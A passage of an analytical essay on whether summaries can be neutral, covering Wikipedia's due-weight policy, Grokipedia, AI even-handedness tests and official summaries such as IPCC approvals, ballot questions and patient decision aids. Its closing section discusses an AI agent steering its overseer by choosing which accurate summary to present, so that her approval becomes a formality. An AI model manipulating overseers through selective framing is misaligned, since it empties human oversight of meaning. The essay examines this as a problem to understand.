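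The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu tested the policy's results by comparing Wikipedia with the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which is written by experts. They took nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and counted phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference was smaller for articles that had more revisions. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and the political slant per word hardly differed between the two encyclopaedias.

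More editing probably helps when editors with opposing views correct each other. But counting phrases can't show whether an article gives due weight, because an article that follows its sources faithfully will also pick up their vocabulary. The same problem affects a 2024 report by Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) recounts the report's finding that Wikipedia had a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative language than left-of-centre ones. The articles may have been unfair, or they may have reflected equally negative sources.

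### Arguments over the opening paragraphs

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found many visitors read only an article's *lead*, the part before the first heading. Editors therefore argue about the lead a great deal.

A dispute usually starts when one editor changes the lead and another undoes the change. Wikipedia advises the first editor to try a compromise and, if someone undoes that too, to start a discussion on the article's talk page. Editors who keep undoing each other's work are breaking the rules. If a long discussion doesn't produce agreement, another editor, often an administrator, closes it and declares the consensus. According to Wikipedia's guidance, which Larry Sanger, its other founder, quotes in an essay, this editor should weigh the strength of each argument under Wikipedia's policies. The number of people on each side also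 matters, but doesn't settle the question.

Wikipedia's policy officially ranks neutrality above consensus, so editors may not agree among themselves to write an article that isn't neutral. On the policy's discussion page, an editor objected that this makes little sense when editors' consensus decides what is neutral in each case. Consensus does decide that, but the rule still affects what editors can argue. They have to claim that an article's lead is in proportion to the sources, and can't win by showing that most editors like it.

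Wikipedia's neutrality policy does not guarantee that an article will leave readers with a neutral opinion of its subject, as the lead of the article on Donald Trump shows. According to Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), the lead ends with statements that people have called many of his comments racist or misogynistic, and that historians ranked him among the worst presidents. Sanger thinks a well-informed reader of a neutral article should be unable to tell what position its writers take on controversial questions. Wales defends the article and says Wikipedia is not to blame if readers come away thinking badly of Trump.

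Wales is in practice giving up neutrality of effect, because a proportionate lead will make readers more critical if the reliable sources are mostly critical. Sanger's test is closer to neutrality of aim, but it can give the wrong result. Writers with no opinion of Trump could fail it by summarising critical sources in proportion, while a writer with a strong opinion could pass it by choosing facts carefully and keeping an even tone.

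### Sanger's alternative

Sanger's wider complaint is that due weight lets established institutions decide disputes. His *Revive the original neutrality policy* proposes that articles should not take sides on divisive topics, even if one side dominates universities or the mainstream media. His *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* adds that editors confuse a substantive question, such as whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, with the editorial question of how the article should describe the disagreement. He thinks editors should seek consensus only on the editorial question.

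He objects that Wikipedia's article on the laboratory-leak theory states as fact, without attribution, that no evidence supports laboratory involvement, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy disagree. He writes that in 2025 editors cited an earlier consensus when they refused to add updated intelligence findings to the article's introduction, saying this would give them undue weight.

The distinction is useful, but steering happens in the editorial question, because editors who agree to describe both views still have to decide how much room each gets and which comes first. If the balance of academic and news sources can't settle that, editors need another way to decide. Giving each view equal room would bring back false balance on questions such as whether vaccines cause autism. Sanger's complaint is stronger when the dispute is about values, because professors and journalists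 have no special authority there.

In *Enable competing articles*, Sanger also suggests letting Wikipedia carry several articles on the same topic, because he thinks editors with a secular, progressive and academic outlook control the single article each topic has now. Wikipedia would then have no canonical summary of a topic. Readers could see where the articles differed, but they would have to read more and choose between them.

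In June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Wikipedia vient de tourner le dos à l’un de ses cofondateurs* (2026), they said they banned him for mobilising his followers on X to sway an internal debate. In *I Co-Founded Wikipedia. Now I’m Banned for Life* (2026), Sanger blames bias and censorship and says Wikipedia pushed him out when he tried to fix them.

### Grokipedia

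Sanger had published his proposals in September 2025. In Blaze Media's *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia?*, he says he believes his interviews about them prompted Elon Musk to announce a rival encyclopaedia. Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, with 885,279 entries that its language model, Grok, had produced. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised the whole truth instead.

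Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all the entries within days. Of these, 56 per cent carried a notice attributing their content to Wikipedia and were almost identical to the originals. Some of the others also contained copied passages, and the two encyclopaedias' entries on an Indian power station shared a grammatical mistake. The encyclopaedias differed more in the sources they cited.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
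|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources on that list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source that Wikipedia blacklists | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sources that outside raters scored at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use a list made by Wikipedia's own editors, which favours Wikipedia, but the last row uses other people's ratings and shows the same pattern. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia, though he did this research independently. Grokipedia did better on academic websites, which made up 19 of its 100 most-cited sources, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's.

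Hadad and colleagues found that Grok mostly kept the structure of Wikipedia's accounts, including who did what to whom. It was more likely to rewrite articles that had many references or that editors were fighting over. The researchers also used a language model to count the sentences of praise and of controversy in the articles' leads. The two encyclopaedias usually gave similar results, but Grokipedia's leads on several American political figures, including Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, had more praise and less controversy.

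Readers can propose changes to Grokipedia, but a language model decides whether to accept them, so the same system evaluates both the evidence for an article and the objections to it. xAI has not disclosed how it produces the articles, as *LLMpedia* (2026) notes.

Vlahos and colleagues examined a later version, from March 2026, in the largest comparison of political neutrality so far. They had four language models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate both encyclopaedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government, on a scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39 per cent of the time and Wikipedia's 30 per cent. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

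The researchers also compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. On Grokipedia, politicians from economically right-wing parties got more favourable articles, and those from socially liberal parties got less favourable ones. Ratings were 0.22 points higher on the five-point scale for each standard deviation a party was further to the right on economics. On Wikipedia, the strongest link was with support for LGBT equality, which went with ratings 0.08 points higher.

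These ratings measure tone better than due weight, because the models judged each article without comparing it to its sources. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgement either. The researchers gave all four models the same definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's policy, but DeepSeek called 87 per cent of articles neutral and Claude only 25 per cent. All four gave the same rating to 24 per cent of articles. They rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias, so the comparison between the encyclopaedias is more reliable than the percentage for either one.

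### Whether the rivalry refutes a canonical summary

Two encyclopaedias that both claim to be neutral may describe the same politician differently because one of them broke its own rules or made mistakes, so the difference doesn't by itself show that no canonical summary of his career exists. *LLMpedia*, for example, found a Grokipedia article that blended three people into one.

A counterexample to the idea of a canonical summary would need two articles that differ despite following the same rule, using the same sources and having the same length. Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite different sources, and Vlahos and colleagues found no definition of neutrality from Grokipedia to compare with Wikipedia's, so it is hard to tell whether Grokipedia breaks its own rules. Agreement between the two encyclopaedias is not evidence for a canonical summary either, because one has often copied the other.

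Disputes within Wikipedia are more informative, since editors working on the same lead share a policy, a set of sources and a rough limit on length. Some may be arguing in bad faith, but the policy also leaves editors to decide how to measure prominence. An editor who counts all the reliable sources on the origin of COVID-19 may reach a different proportion from one who gives more weight to recent intelligence reports. Both would be following the policy, just as Armstrong's valet could pick a representative set of photographs in more than one way.

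The stronger reason to doubt that such a lead exists is still the mathematical one, that readers want to know different things. A short lead may not have room for both the tax policies one voter cares about and the court appointments that matter to another. Giving each topic space in proportion to its coverage in the sources would settle what goes in, but the lead would then follow the sources' emphasis instead of the readers' interests.

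### Eight approximations for AI assistants

An AI assistant answers political questions from millions of people, many of whom never see a second answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why no assistant can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of the intention behind it. Developers train models on human writing and ratings, both of which have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some slanted answers.

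These reasons count most clearly against neutrality of effect. A neutral intention may exist even if intentions are hard to know, and the researchers accept that people who already hold values such as tolerance may be able to justify political principles neutrally, which is a narrower kind of neutrality. Their practical conclusion relies on Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or all the systems in use, and judge each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

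| Level | Approximation | What it involves | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information instead | Clarity, user's control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
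| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | User's control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

An assistant can steer users even when it avoids their question. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the present share is 30 per cent, the user may take this as an endorsement. Reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all reasonable views, requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and there are soon too many to fit in one answer. Labelling a model's bias also has limits, since people can be influenced by a model they know to be biased.

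For an overseer, uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. A uniform agent would show everyone the same three flood-defence considerations, including an overseer who cares most about wildlife. A reflective agent would include wildlife for her, which helps her decide according to her own priorities, but it might also pick facts that support the plan she already prefers. An agent can adapt to her priorities without adapting to the conclusion she expects, but Fisher and colleagues' description of the approximation does not separate the two.

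They also tested how models answered questions on voting, human rights, political opinions, conspiracy theories and harmful requests. Dai and Xiao put the total at nine models and 7,314 queries. Fisher and colleagues discuss four models in detail: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers chose the approach they wanted to see for each kind of question, and described these choices as subjective.

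GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices. It presented several views on 99 per cent of questions about political opinions and refused all the harmful requests. Llama failed to refuse 30 per cent of the harmful requests and R1 83 per cent. R1 also took a side on 21 per cent of the opinion questions. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude presented several views 69 per cent of the time. The researchers had decided in advance that those rights are not open to reasonable dispute, and whether Claude's answers were a fault depends on whether that is true.

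GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with the labels 75 per cent of the time in a small sample. The models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. The test showed which approximations the models used but did not measure the trade-offs in the table, which come from the researchers' reasoning.

### How developers test for even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair sets the same task from opposite political sides, such as making the case for the Republican approach to health care and making the case for the Democratic one. A version of Claude then grades whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95 per cent of the pairs but acknowledged opposing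 views in only 46 per cent. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by arguing each side equally forcefully, even though a user who asks for only one side sees only that side.

This is procedural neutrality, which requires equal treatment rather than due weight. Anthropic sets this standard by choosing the pairs and the grader. The choice of grader probably matters, because the four models differed widely in strictness when they judged the encyclopaedias.

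The test would be hard to adapt to a decision without political sides. For the flood-defence plans, a tester could swap the labels "plan A" and "plan B" and check that the rest of the summary stays the same, but an agent that always left out wildlife would still pass.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own test in October 2025. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Selective coverage comes closest to steering by selection. But detecting it requires a standard for which perspectives an answer should include and how much weight each deserves, and that standard comes from OpenAI's instructions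 and the grading model.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. An overseer can learn little from this figure, because it covers all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics.

### Rules on selective emphasis and government purchases

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behaviour that cover selective emphasis. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways it might do so. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution forbids Claude from intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as Claude doesn't mislead anyone.

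These rules require a neutral aim. Neither of the brother's messages about the flat would have broken either rule, because he had no agenda and wasn't trying to mislead his sister. The Model Spec goes further in a separate rule, which tells the assistant to explain how much support each view has and divide its attention accordingly. This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, except that the assistant judges the support alone, without a talk page where others can object.

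In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires nonpartisan models. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

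The second principle also mainly concerns aim, because it covers what developers do intentionally. Its exception for judgements that the user can see resembles Fisher and colleagues' output transparency. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so the government has set part of the standard itself. People who regard those ideas as ordinary fairness will not accept the rule as neutral, which illustrates the argument that a definition of neutrality already favours some values. Fisher and colleagues warn that restricting how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order avoids some of that difficulty by covering only what the government buys. But each agency judges whether a model complies, and the same agency may rely on that model's summaries to make decisions.

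## Official summaries for voters, patients and governments

Public bodies were summarising complicated questions for the people who had to decide them long before anyone wrote neutrality rules for AI assistants. Governments negotiate climate treaties using a summary of the science. Voters answer a referendum question of one or two lines, and patients choose treatments after reading a leaflet or talking to a counsellor. People object loudly when they think a summary is slanted, so the institutions that write them have developed careful procedures.

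### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports were used to judge newspaper coverage of global warming, publishes its assessments in long volumes, each with a Summary for Policymakers. Scientists draft the summary, and governments then approve it line by line.

In an approval session, as De Pryck describes it in *Governmental Approval*, delegates spend about a week going through the draft on a screen that shows every change. The scientists sit on a podium and judge whether each proposed change fits the evidence. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they talk to the scientists at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, they move to a formal group chaired by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If the objections continue,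 the meeting can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. According to *Politics of Approval*, governments often receive the final draft only a day before the session, and sometimes an hour before.

The procedure protects the summary better against false additions than against omissions. Changing a sentence without the scientists' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, but governments can agree to delete a true sentence. The scientists' main defence is to threaten to leave. De Pryck recounts how the philosopher John Broome and other authors made this threat when governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

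### The missing figures of 2014

In April 2014, representatives of 107 countries met in Berlin to approve a summary of ways to limit climate change. Figures in the draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the three-day argument that followed.

The scientists defended the groups on technical grounds. They said income was the strongest determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and researchers used it widely. Using four groups made countries as similar as possible within each group and as different as possible between groups. Dividing the world into developed and developing countries would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions were still low.

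The opponents, including some developing countries, replied that income does not capture history and that grouping countries by their income at one moment biases the results. In a written objection quoted by Third World Network, Saudi Arabia said that comparisons between groups are unreliable when some countries move from one to another. Opponents also pointed out that delegates would use the summary to negotiate a new climate agreement.

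An invented example shows why the grouping mattered. Suppose that over ten years yearly emissions rise by 6 units in upper-middle-income countries and by 2 in lower-middle-income countries, and stay the same in the richest and poorest. A chart of the four groups would show the upper-middle group as responsible for most of the rise. A chart of developed and developing countries would show a rise of 8 in the developing world, which includes the poorest countries, whose emissions had not changed. A chart of all emissions since 1850 might show the rich countries as responsible for most of the total. All three charts would be accurate, but each would help a different side in the negotiations.

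The scientists offered to keep similar groups but to use the word "income" only in a footnote. The delegates still could not agree on what to call the groups, so they deleted three figures that used income groups, one that used regions, and the related text. One country suggested pointing readers to the chapters that contained the material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the delegates removed those references too. The information stayed in the full report, as the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, noted when it compared the summary with a leaked draft. But a policymaker who read only the summary would not have known to look for it.

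Another dispute in Berlin concerned the section on international cooperation. Its lead author, the economist Robert Stavins, told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the session removed about 75 per cent of his text. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he writes that governments found the deleted passages inconsistent with their negotiating positions but did not question the science in them. The three scientists who chaired the working group replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that his questions about the procedure were relevant and important.

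Christopher Field and Katharine Mach, who worked on another volume, deny that approval fundamentally warps the summaries. Field called the result entirely consistent with the science, though he admitted that some sentences had picked up qualifications like decorations on a Christmas tree. He and Stavins may both be right, because deletions can change what readers conclude even if every remaining sentence agrees with the science.

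Nobody has tested in an experiment how approval affects governments' decisions. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate, and campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in court. Yet approving a summary commits a government to little. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5 °C of warming but had the minutes record that it did not endorse all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a statement that "welcomed" the report.

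### Can advice be relevant and neutral?

The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but neutral about it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt that scientists can be neutral in this way. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that the amount depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the problem of *inductive risk*.

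The problem arises whenever a summary leaves out something uncertain. The Berlin summary attributed the rise in yearly emissions between 2000 and 2010 to energy supply (47 per cent), industry (30), transport (11) and buildings (3). India asked why these figures did not add up to 100. The scientists said the rest came from farming, forestry and other land use, which they had omitted because those figures were too uncertain. That was a reasonable standard of evidence, but it left out the sector that someone responsible for forests would most want to know about.

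Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* how the IPCC's 2007 report excluded some extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Critics said this was a disservice to the people who plan coastal cities. Suppose a city would lose 20 times as much from an extreme rise it hadn't prepared for as it would cost to prepare. It should prepare if the probability of that rise is above 5 per cent. If the IPCC reported only what it was 90 per cent sure of, the city would not learn about the risk from the report.

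Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, accept that facts and values are entangled and propose a way for scientists to advise governments anyway. Ottmar Edenhofer had been one of the chairmen in Berlin, where he compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Under the usual division of labour, politicians set a goal and scientists work out how to reach it. He and Kowarsch think this fails because the means can give people reason to change the goal. A government that aims to limit warming to 2 °C might choose a different goal after learning that the cheapest way requires so many energy crops that food prices would rise. They think scientists should therefore map several routes, each with its goal, means and side effects, and leave the choice to the public and its representatives.

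A map of this kind leaves more of the decision to the reader than a single recommendation does. But there are far too many possible routes to map, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that choosing which to include could introduce bias. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other interested people in the choice and include routes that reflect rival values.

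The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown objected in 2017 that Edenhofer and Kowarsch's proposal can't hand all the value judgements over to policymakers. Scientists make them throughout their work, for example when they choose a model, discard a doubtful study or decide which side effects to measure. There are too many of these choices to present each one as an alternative, so the map already contains them when policymakers first see it. *Climate science advice and values*, a thesis on the proposal, also concludes that it doesn't escape the problem of inductive risk.

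Mahony's account of bioenergy with carbon capture, in which power stations burn plants and store the carbon dioxide underground, supports the objection. Many routes in the IPCC's 2014 report relied heavily on this technology, although nobody had shown that it would work on that scale. Critics accused the modellers of telling policymakers that their targets were still within reach. No one had recommended the technology, but governments then began to include it in their plans. Other researchers worry that the same models left out more radical options, such as giving up economic growth as a goal.

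The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave another answer to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let each reader decide how much risk to take, as the two fruit growers did with their frost forecast. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and readers are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. It concludes that climate science does not meet these conditions. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, adds the ethical objection that scientists who retreat into hedged statements may be shifting responsibility to others when they ought to offer their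 own judgement.

The philosopher Ahmad Elabbar argues that using the same high standard of evidence for every finding can be unjust. If scientists have studied some regions much less than others, fewer findings about those regions will meet the standard, and the people there will learn less about their own risks.

A map can still be better than a recommendation, even though Havstad and Brown seem right that no map is free of its makers' values. A delegate who sees four routes and their side effects can reject one because of its effect on food prices, which she could not do if she saw only a target. *On Elephants and Octopuses* discusses a proposal to go further and have several groups of experts each give openly partial advice that combines science, ethics and politics. Readers would then see some of the disagreement that a single summary hides, though they would have to reconcile the groups'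 advice themselves.

### The wording of a referendum question

A ballot question is an extreme case of a summary because many voters read nothing else about the measure. In 1997 campaigners in Houston, Texas, petitioned for a vote on banning both discrimination and preferential treatment by the city. The city council instead asked voters whether to end affirmative action for women and minorities. Voters rejected the proposal by about 55 to 45 per cent, and the campaigners went to court over the wording.

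Experiments can show what effect a different wording would have had, which a single vote can't. The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan reported in 2015 that changing the description of a measure changed how many people supported it. The effect was much smaller when participants also learned which interest groups had endorsed each side. Wording therefore probably matters most for obscure measures, where voters have little other information.

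In the United Kingdom, the Electoral Commission, an independent public body, tests proposed questions on voters and consults campaigners and plain-language experts. For the 2016 referendum, the government first proposed "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. People understood the question, but it mentioned only one of the two outcomes, and some thought it favoured staying. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with a full statement of each option, and Parliament agreed. An earlier draft, which the Commission assessed in 2013, asked whether the country "should be a member", but some people did not know that it already was one.

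These tests measured what voters understood and whether they thought the wording was fair, but not how each version would have affected the vote. The final question also grouped several different plans under "leave", which covered both staying in the European single market and quitting it. Even if the wording favoured neither side, the two options left out the issue that divided Parliament for the next three years.

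### A wrong number in Switzerland

Before a national vote in Switzerland, the government sends every voter a booklet explaining the measure. By law, the explanation must be short and factual and take account of the views of significant minorities. When citizens have proposed the measure by petition, their committee supplies its own arguments for the booklet, so the government does not have to summarise its opponents' case.

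In February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra tax that some couples pay because they are married. The government's booklet for voters put the number of affected couples with two incomes at about 80,000. The initiative lost by 50.8 to 49.2 per cent, a margin of about 55,000 votes. Two years later the government admitted that its estimate had left out two-income couples with children and that the number was closer to 454,000. In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a national vote. It considered the error so serious and the vote so close that correct information might have changed the outcome.

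The court could act because the booklet contained a plainly wrong number. The government could have steered voters just as much with the right number by giving it as a share of all taxpayers, which would have sounded small, or by putting it on the last page. Swiss law requires official information to be balanced, but a judge would find it much harder to decide which emphasis was correct than to identify a wrong number. The remedy also came three years late, and the backers withdrew the initiative in 2020 without a second vote.

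### Voters who write for other voters

The official pamphlet that Oregon sends to voters sometimes includes a one-page statement by a panel of citizens about a ballot measure. The organisers of this process, the Citizens' Initiative Review, draw about two dozen voters by lot so that the panel resembles the electorate in age, party and other respects. The panel spends several days questioning campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then writes up its main findings and the best arguments for and against the measure.

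One of the first panels, in 2010, considered longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. By the end, 21 of its 24 members opposed the measure, and the panel's statement reported this count. In a survey experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, voters who read the statement knew more about the measure and were much less likely to support it. The measure passed anyway, perhaps partly because many Oregonians never read the statement.

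The panel had no obvious reason to favour either side, so the statement was close to neutral in aim, but its effect was large. That may be good if people changed their minds because they had learned something. But the statement combined facts with a verdict, and some readers may simply have followed the 21 people who had studied the question. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the statement with a version that omitted the count.

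### Decision aids for patients

A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between treatments or deciding whether to have a test. It describes the options and usually helps readers work out what matters to them. An international group of researchers, clinicians and patients publishes standards for these aids. These include that an aid should present the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, give the chances of different outcomes out of the same total, such as 100 people, and be tested on patients who face the decision.

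Many more experiments have tested decision aids than any of the other summaries in this section. In January 2024, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of them, in which Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than people who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 75 per cent more likely to make a choice that matched their informed values.

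Decision aids also change what people choose. The review's previous edition, from 2017, found that people who used them were 14 per cent less likely to choose major elective surgery, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance. Men who used one were 12 per cent less likely to have a blood test for prostate cancer. People may have been agreeing to surgery without knowing its risks, so an aid that left these rates unchanged would not necessarily be better. The finding that users' choices matched their values more often suggests that at least some of the change was an improvement.

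A balanced decision aid can still steer its readers through choices that the standards leave open, such as whether to present risks or benefits first. In 2010 Peter Ubel and colleagues tested an aid on 663 women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a preventive drug. Women who read about the drug's risks first viewed it more favorably than women who read about its benefits first. The difference disappeared among those who also read about other risks to their health. An aid has to start with something, and without this experiment its designers would probably not have known that the order mattered.

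### Counselling without advice

Genetic counsellors help people understand inherited conditions and decide about tests, often during pregnancy. The profession adopted the ideal of *non-directive* counselling, in which the counsellor explains the facts and supports the client but does not recommend a decision. It did so partly to distance itself from the eugenics movement, which had pressed people not to have children.

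Counsellors have found this hard. In 1997 Susan Michie and colleagues analysed transcripts of 131 consultations and found an average of about six pieces of advice and six value judgements in each. Who does the counselling may matter too. In 2002 Theresa Marteau and colleagues reported on pregnancies in which tests had found Klinefelter syndrome, an often mild condition in which boys have an extra X chromosome. Women were more likely to continue the pregnancy if a genetics specialist had been involved in the counselling. The researchers did not assign women to counsellors at random, so the women may have differed in other ways, but specialists and other doctors may well describe the condition differently.

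The British geneticist Angus Clarke argued in 1991 that non-directive counselling is impossible in prenatal testing. When a clinic offers a test, it implies that accepting would be sensible, and so hints that ending the pregnancy would be a reasonable response to a bad result. The offer has this influence however careful the counsellor is afterwards. The psychologist Seymour Kessler replied in 1997 that the profession had misunderstood its ideal of non-directiveness. In his view, counselling is directive when it uses pressure or deception to lead someone to a particular decision. A non-directive counsellor may influence clients a good deal, as long as she helps them think and decide for themselves.

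Clarke is right if non-directive counselling requires neutrality of effect, because a clinic must either offer the test or not. Kessler's definition requires only neutrality of aim and good help with reasoning, which a counsellor can achieve, but it doesn't solve Clarke's problem with the offer. A clinic could reduce that problem by first asking a couple whether they would want to know about the condition.

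### Formats, tests and opponents

All of these procedures limit the writer's freedom, but they do so at different points.

| Summary | Who writes it | Main check | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Scientists | Governments approve every line | Before publication |
| UK referendum question | Government and Parliament | Electoral Commission tests it on voters | Before the vote |
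| Swiss voting booklet | Government, with the petitioners' own arguments | Courts | Usually after the vote |
| Oregon panel's statement | Voters drawn by lot | Questioning of both campaigns | While the panel writes |
| Patient decision aid | Researchers and clinicians | Published standards and tests on patients | Before and during use |

A fixed format stops writers from adjusting the layout to suit a conclusion. It also makes some faults easy to detect, such as a decision aid that gives the benefits of surgery in numbers but its risks only in words. The procedure is neutral, but the format still favours the information it has a space for. An aid that covers survival and side effects but omits time off work may lead a self-employed patient to the wrong choice.

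Tests on readers catch problems that a careful writer would miss, such as voters' uncertainty about whether their country was in the European Union. They can also reveal steering by showing that two fair versions produce different opinions, as the tamoxifen experiment did. But to choose between those versions, designers need another standard, such as how well readers understand the risks or how often their choices match their values.

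Opponents are good at noticing slant against themselves, and a summary that both sides have approved is harder for either to dismiss later. But the result depends on what they can do about a sentence they dislike. In Berlin, governments could block it. If the supporters of each flood-defence plan could strike out every consideration that counted against theirs, all six considerations would disappear. The Swiss petitioners can instead add their own text, which keeps more information but makes the booklet longer. Neither power helps those with no representative, such as wildlife in the flood-defence dispute, unless someone thinks to invite a person to speak for them.

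These procedures also take time. The Berlin session lasted six days, and an Oregon panel needs several days to produce a single page. A society can spend days on a summary for a treaty or a referendum, but hardly for each decision that an AI agent might put to its overseer in an afternoon.

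## Whether asking the overseer still has a point

An agent that puts dozens of decisions to its overseer in an afternoon may be able to predict how she will respond to each summary. Suppose its predictions are perfect. In the flood-defence example, it has several honest summaries to choose from and knows which ones lead her to plan A and which to plan B, so by choosing a summary it chooses the plan. Her approval is then a formality, and the agent might as well have started building without asking her. Participants in the debate over *The limits of corrigibility* discussed a similar complaint, that informing people is "pointless" if the AI could get them to the same outcome anyway.

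### Foreseen choices

Predicting a choice is different from making it. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the fish, but the customer still chooses it. In the discussion of Petrov and the two texts, one participant compared this with the problem of free will. If people can make real choices in a world where physical laws determine everything, Petrov can make one even though the AI knows what it will be.

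Now suppose the waiter has two accurate menus and knows that this customer will order fish from one and steak from the other. The customer still chooses his meal, but the waiter determines which meal that will be by choosing which menu to give him. The participant accepted that the AI is in this position. It chooses between two futures, and Petrov makes his own decision in each.

The waiter could hand out the menus in turn, or give the one with larger print to a customer who has forgotten his glasses. Either way, he would no longer be choosing a menu to get a particular dinner ordered. Similarly, an agent could choose a text for its accuracy and brevity and ignore its prediction of what the overseer will decide, as Christiano proposed, though its choice would still affect the decision.

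For an overseer, the reason the agent can predict her answer matters more. The customer's taste still determines his order, so the waiter's prediction would fail if that taste changed. But some messages make the reader's taste almost irrelevant. Anyone could predict that the woman looking for a flat will say yes if she is told only that it is bright, quiet and ten minutes from her office, however much she hates stairs. Nearly any reader would give the same answer to such a message, so the agent learns nothing about her from it.

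### What her answer can change

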